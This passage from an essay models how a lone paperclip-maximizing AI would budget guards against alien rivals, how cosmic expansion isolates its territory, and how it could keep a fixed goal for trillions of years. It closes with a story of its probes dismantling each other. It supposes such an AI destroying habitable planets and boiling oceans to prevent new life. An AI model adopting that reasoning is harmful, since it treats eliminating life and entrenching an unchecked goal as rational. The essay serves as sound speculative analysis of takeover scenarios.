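This share is between 1 and 99 percent only if b is between about 0.01 and 100, a range of four powers of ten. If b could lie anywhere within 60 powers of ten, with each power equally likely, the chance of it falling in that range would be about 7 percent. The paper compares this to dropping an unknown chemical into a row of beakers of water, where it will probably dissolve in nearly all of them or in almost none. A nearly full universe is hard to reconcile with Earth's history, since for most of that time Earth had no multicellular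 life, let alone a civilization. That leaves a nearly empty universe, unless grabby aliens have filled everywhere except the region around us.

Both arguments depend on how low the unknown numbers could be. Nobody has found a lower limit, so anyone can make an empty universe look more likely by extending the range downward. The arguments give good reason to take that possibility seriously, but not to assign it an exact probability.

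Even if a maximizer knew it was alone in the observable universe, it couldn't rule out rivals from farther away. The philosopher Toby Ord worked out the relevant distances in *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021). The observable universe extends 46.4 billion light-years in every direction. A civilization that started today could reach some of the same galaxies as an AI from Earth only if it was within 33 billion light-years, a sphere with about a third of the observable universe's volume. But a civilization that started soon after the Big Bang could matter even if it began 79 billion light-years away, and a sphere of that radius has five times the volume of the observable universe. An AI from Earth couldn't search most of that larger sphere before deciding how many guards to build.

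### Vigilance as insurance

A maximizer that can't be certain it is alone can treat vigilance as insurance. Let g be the share of its resources that it puts into guards, p the chance that a rival comes, and a a measure of how well the guards work. If a rival comes, the maximizer loses a fraction e^(−ag) of its output. With no guards it loses everything. Its expected output, as a fraction of the most it could make, is

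(1 − g)(1 − p × e^(−ag))

This is only an illustration, made up for the purpose, and so are the values that follow.

Consider the first tiny share of guards. It takes g out of production, and the maximizer would have kept that output with probability 1 − p, so the expected loss is g(1 − p). If a rival comes, these guards save a fraction of about ag, so the expected gain is pag. Guarding pays only if the gain is larger than the loss, which means

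pa > 1 − p, or p > 1/(1 + a)

If a is 1,000, putting a thousandth of its resources into guards would save 63 percent of the maximizer's output from a rival. The threshold is then 1/1,001, or about 0.1 percent. If the chance of a rival is lower than that, the maximizer should have no guards of this kind. If it is higher, the best share is the one at which a little more guarding takes exactly as much as it saves:

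e^(ag) = p(1 + a(1 − g))

With p at 10 percent, the best share is about 0.46 percent. Guards then raise expected output from 90 percent of the maximum to 99.4 percent. The next table varies how well the guards work.

| Effectiveness of guards (a) | Lowest chance of a rival that justifies any guards | Best share if the chance is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.1% | 0.87% |
| 100 | 0.99% | 2.3% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.46% |
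| 1,000,000 | 0.0001% | 0.0012% |

More effective guards are worth keeping even when rivals are less likely, but the maximizer needs fewer of them. The largest share in the table is for moderately effective guards. If defense is as easy as Millidge believes, a maximizer that was probably alone would still have a reason to keep a guard force, but only a tiny one.

Real defenses mix equipment that takes little material with equipment that takes a lot. A few telescopes might save much more per ton than the billionth laser, so a maximizer that came to think rivals less likely would scrap lasers first and keep the telescopes longest. Even if the chance of a rival fell to one in a billion, a billionth of a very large territory could still be worth more than the material needed for some defenses. This calculation doesn't settle whether any of them should think, because it is the same whether or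 not a defense has a mind.

### How quiet ages lower the risk

Each age that passes without a rival is evidence that none exists. If q is the initial chance that rivals exist, and r is the chance that existing rivals would show up in any one age, the chance that they exist after n quiet ages is

q(1 − r)ⁿ / (q(1 − r)ⁿ + 1 − q)

Multiplying by r gives the chance that a rival arrives in the next age, which could last 100 million years. The table starts with even odds that rivals exist and sets r at 10 percent and the guards' a at 1,000.

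| Quiet ages so far | Chance that rivals exist | Chance of one in the next age | Best share for guards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5% | 0.39% |
| 10 | 26% | 2.6% | 0.33% |
| 20 | 11% | 1.1% | 0.24% |
| 40 | 1.5% | 0.15% | 0.04% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 0.05% | None |

The chance of a rival in the next age drops below the 0.1 percent threshold after 44 quiet ages, or 4.4 billion years. By then the maximizer would still see about a 1 percent chance that rivals existed, but it would do better to turn its last guards into paperclips.

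The calculation fails for rivals that hide. Ord describes how a civilization could spread through billions of galaxies without anyone outside noticing. In each galaxy, it would delay visible activity until light from that activity could no longer get beyond the territory it would eventually hold. Waiting would waste some starlight, but stars turn less than a thousandth of their mass into light, so a civilization with better ways to use matter would lose little. Two such civilizations could stay invisible to each other until they collided. As Dam argues, an agent can never be sure that its list of neighbors is complete.

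A long peace is also weak evidence against rivals that the guards deter. If a neighbor is waiting for the lasers to disappear, the maximizer should expect peace while they are in place, even for a billion years. It could leave one galaxy unguarded as a test, but a patient rival wouldn't attack it. The possibility of such a rival is the best reason to keep guards after a long peace. Keeping them doesn't require much thinking, though, because working lasers would deter the rival whether or not a mind was running behind them.

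### What would a singleton still watch for?

A *singleton* is a single decision-maker with no rival inside its domain. A maximizer alone in its part of the universe would be one. It could still face a rival if new life arose on one of its planets and eventually built its own machines.

How serious this danger is depends on why the maximizer is alone. If it is alone because life hardly ever starts, its own planets are safe because life is unlikely to start there either. In the calculation above, for the maximizer to be alone in the observable universe, life had to start on fewer than about 3 in 10¹⁴ suitable planets. If a tenth of all stars have such a planet, life would appear in only about one in every 3,000 galaxies like ours. But if the rare step comes after life starts, simple life could be everywhere. *Do SETI Optimists Have a Fine-Tuning Problem?* stresses that its pessimism about civilizations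 doesn't extend to life in general.

A singleton would still have plenty of time to stop new rivals from evolving. Life on Earth took about four billion years to produce a species that could leave the planet, and our ancestors took roughly three million to get from stone tools to spacecraft. A machine that visited every planet once in a million years would have had about three chances to find toolmakers here before they launched anything, and thousands of chances to find life. It might not recognize life very unlike ours, but it could prevent such life without recognizing it. Boiling all of Earth's oceans would take about as much energy as the Sun gives off in ten seconds. A paperclip maximizer could do better still by taking habitable planets apart first, which would both end the danger and give it wire.

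The AI's own machines might cause more trouble than newly evolved life. They would be everywhere from the start, already have advanced technology, and could go wrong much faster than life could evolve. The AI would have the problem of keeping them working toward its goal even if it never met an alien.

### When rivals can no longer arrive

Space between distant galaxies is stretching, like a rubber band with galaxies marked on it. Light always crosses a light-year in a year, but the distance still ahead of it grows. In the long run, according to Ord, distances will double every 12 billion years, which is a growth rate H of about 5.8 percent per billion years. If light is at a distance D from its target, that distance changes at the rate

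HD − c

where c is the speed of light. Light gets there only if the distance shrinks from the start, which requires D to be less than c/H, or about 17.3 billion light-years. At this rate of expansion, light would need about 15 billion years to reach a galaxy that was 10 billion light-years away when it set out. It would need about 70 billion years if the galaxy was 17 billion light-years away, and it would never reach one at 17.4 billion.

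This boundary is the cosmological *event horizon*. Expansion hasn't quite settled into its long-run rate, so the horizon today is slightly closer, at 16.5 billion light-years. It encloses about 20 billion galaxies, less than 5 percent of those in the observable universe. A ship that maintains half the speed of light can get half as far as light, so it can reach any galaxy within an eighth of that volume.

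| Average speed | How far a ship leaving now could get (in today's distances) | Galaxies within reach |
|---|---|---|
| Light speed (the limit) | 16.5 billion light-years | 20 billion |
| 90% of light speed | 14.9 billion light-years | 15 billion |
| 50% of light speed | 8.3 billion light-years | 2.5 billion |
| 10% of light speed | 1.7 billion light-years | 20 million |

About three galaxies pass out of reach every year, so waiting 10 million years before leaving would lose about 0.2 percent of the reachable galaxies, and waiting a billion years would lose about 20 percent. A maximizer that was sure it was alone would have no reason to keep thinking forever, but it would not have to stop quickly either. It could do 10 million years of research before leaving if this improved its eventual output by more than 0.2 percent.

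The Milky Way belongs to a group of 55 galaxies that gravity will hold together as the universe expands. They will eventually merge, while everything else recedes. The physicists Krauss and Scherrer estimate in *The Return of a Static Universe and the End of Cosmology* (2007) that all other galaxies will have passed the horizon about 100 billion years from now. Ord calculates about 150 billion years and cites another estimate of 175 billion. Other groups and clusters will become isolated at about the same time. An attacker that can average only half the speed of light has to leave about 12 billion years before the cutoff for light, because distances double in that time.

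An attack launched just before the cutoff could still arrive long after it, but it would be feeble. Suppose an enemy fires a laser when its target is 99.9 percent of the way to the horizon. The light arrives about 120 billion years later, after distances have grown a thousandfold. Each particle of light then has a thousandth of its original energy, and the particles arrive a thousand times less often, so the beam has a millionth of its original power, and spreading weakens it further. A projectile would also weaken, because it loses momentum as space expands and needs its engine to keep up its speed.

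After that, a maximizer needs no guards against outsiders. Isolation also splits its own territory into regions that can never affect each other again. Neither a mutiny nor vacuum decay could spread from one group of galaxies to the next. The only rivals left would be those already inside the same group. The largest bound clusters have radii of about 10 million light-years, so one that touches the border could extend up to 20 million light-years inside it. In a territory 500 million light-years in radius, at most about 12 percent of the matter is close enough to the border to belong to a cluster that a neighbor might share. The standoff could continue in those shared clusters, but the maximizer could turn its guards everywhere else into paperclips.

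The maximizer would need good records to know this. Krauss and Scherrer show that observers who evolve in the distant future will see one galaxy in a universe that looks empty and unchanging. The other galaxies, whose motion shows that space is expanding, will have faded from view, and the faint radiation left over from the Big Bang will have wavelengths too long to pass through the thin gas inside a galaxy. These observers couldn't work out that a horizon existed, so they wouldn't know it protected them. An AI with records from our era would know, and keeping those records takes storage but very little thought.

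All this assumes that dark energy, the unknown cause of the accelerating expansion, keeps a constant density. Physicists describe it by a number w, the ratio of its pressure to its energy density, which is −1 if the density is constant. Ord reported in 2021 that measurements put w within about 10 percent of −1. Any value between −1 and −1/3 would still limit how many galaxies a civilization can reach. Below −1, expansion would eventually tear apart everything from galaxies to atoms, including the paperclips. Above −1/3, anyone could travel any distance, given enough time. In an infinite universe, a maximizer would then eventually meet rivals, however rare they were, and the outside threat would never completely end. But most matter may have decayed by the time distant rivals arrived, leaving little to fight over.

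### How long could a lone maximizer stay the same?

If outsiders can't interfere, the maximizer's future depends on its own stability. Forethought argues that AI could keep an institution pursuing a fixed goal for at least millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. It considers alien civilizations the most likely cause of failure over that time. Leaving them aside, it thinks a stable order lasting a trillion years is more likely than not to be possible. An institution that controlled its whole group of galaxies when the group became isolated would never face outside interference again.

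Error correction can preserve an AI's stored goal, but an AI that learns may still end up pursuing a different one. The risk is lower if the AI stores its goal separately from everything it learns. Human values seem to be spread across many habits and intuitions, and an AI built that way could drift from its original goal.

Besides regular resets, Forethought suggests having machines that learn little supervise those that learn a lot. When something new comes up, an institution could also start several fresh copies of the original AI, let them study the case separately and follow the majority. If each copy has one chance in 1,000 of going wrong, and they fail independently, a majority of five will go wrong about once in 100 million decisions, and a majority of seven about once in 30 billion.

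A very cautious institution could go further and halt all progress. Like Bostrom's static society, this would matter little to a paperclip maximizer. Supervision requires judgment only while there is learning to supervise, so a maximizer could end both the learning and the supervision. The surest way to keep its goal for a trillion years may therefore be to stop thinking, except for waking a few stored minds when something unexpected happens.

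A permanent stop also becomes likely if the maximizer drifts, because the stop can't be undone and even a small chance of it adds up over time. If there is a 1 percent chance in any million years that a maximizer will switch to fixed machinery for good, the chance that it will do so within 500 million years is over 99 percent. To keep thinking for longer, it would need a reason to guard against the change, and it has few such reasons without rivals.

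A lone maximizer would still have some problems to solve, such as how to reach difficult matter and get the most out of its last energy. Stars will keep forming for between 1 and 100 trillion years. If they form for 10 trillion, outsiders can still arrive only during the first 150 billion years, or 1.5 percent of that time. But a maximizer might not use the rest, because it could make most of its paperclips in the first few billion years. Its guards might then be the last machines still running by the time isolation makes them unnecessary.

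### The last probes

The short story about A and D covers this ending at greater length than any argument does. In the story, A must fight for as long as one of D's probes survives. This overlooks the cosmological horizon, which would end the war for every group of galaxies that A held alone. The war is no longer part of the story by the final chapter anyway.

In the chapter's galaxy, about half of the usable matter has become paperclips and the other half probes. To make more paperclips, the probes have to use each other as material. When two meet and have no better way to choose which survives, the one that has made more paperclips does. Each meeting leaves fewer minds, and A's collective intelligence declines. The survivors gather around the black hole at the galaxy's center and live on its faint radiation, which yields one more paperclip every few eons. The energy they can still collect,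 rather than any enemy, keeps them about as intelligent as humans.

When the black hole explodes, they turn the energy into paperclips and then go back to dismantling each other until only two old friends remain. The two compare their totals, and the one with the lower total agrees to become paperclips. The other takes it apart slowly to avoid wasting energy. Then it waits for a set time in case another probe arrives, and begins to take apart its own body, counting the paperclips as it makes them.
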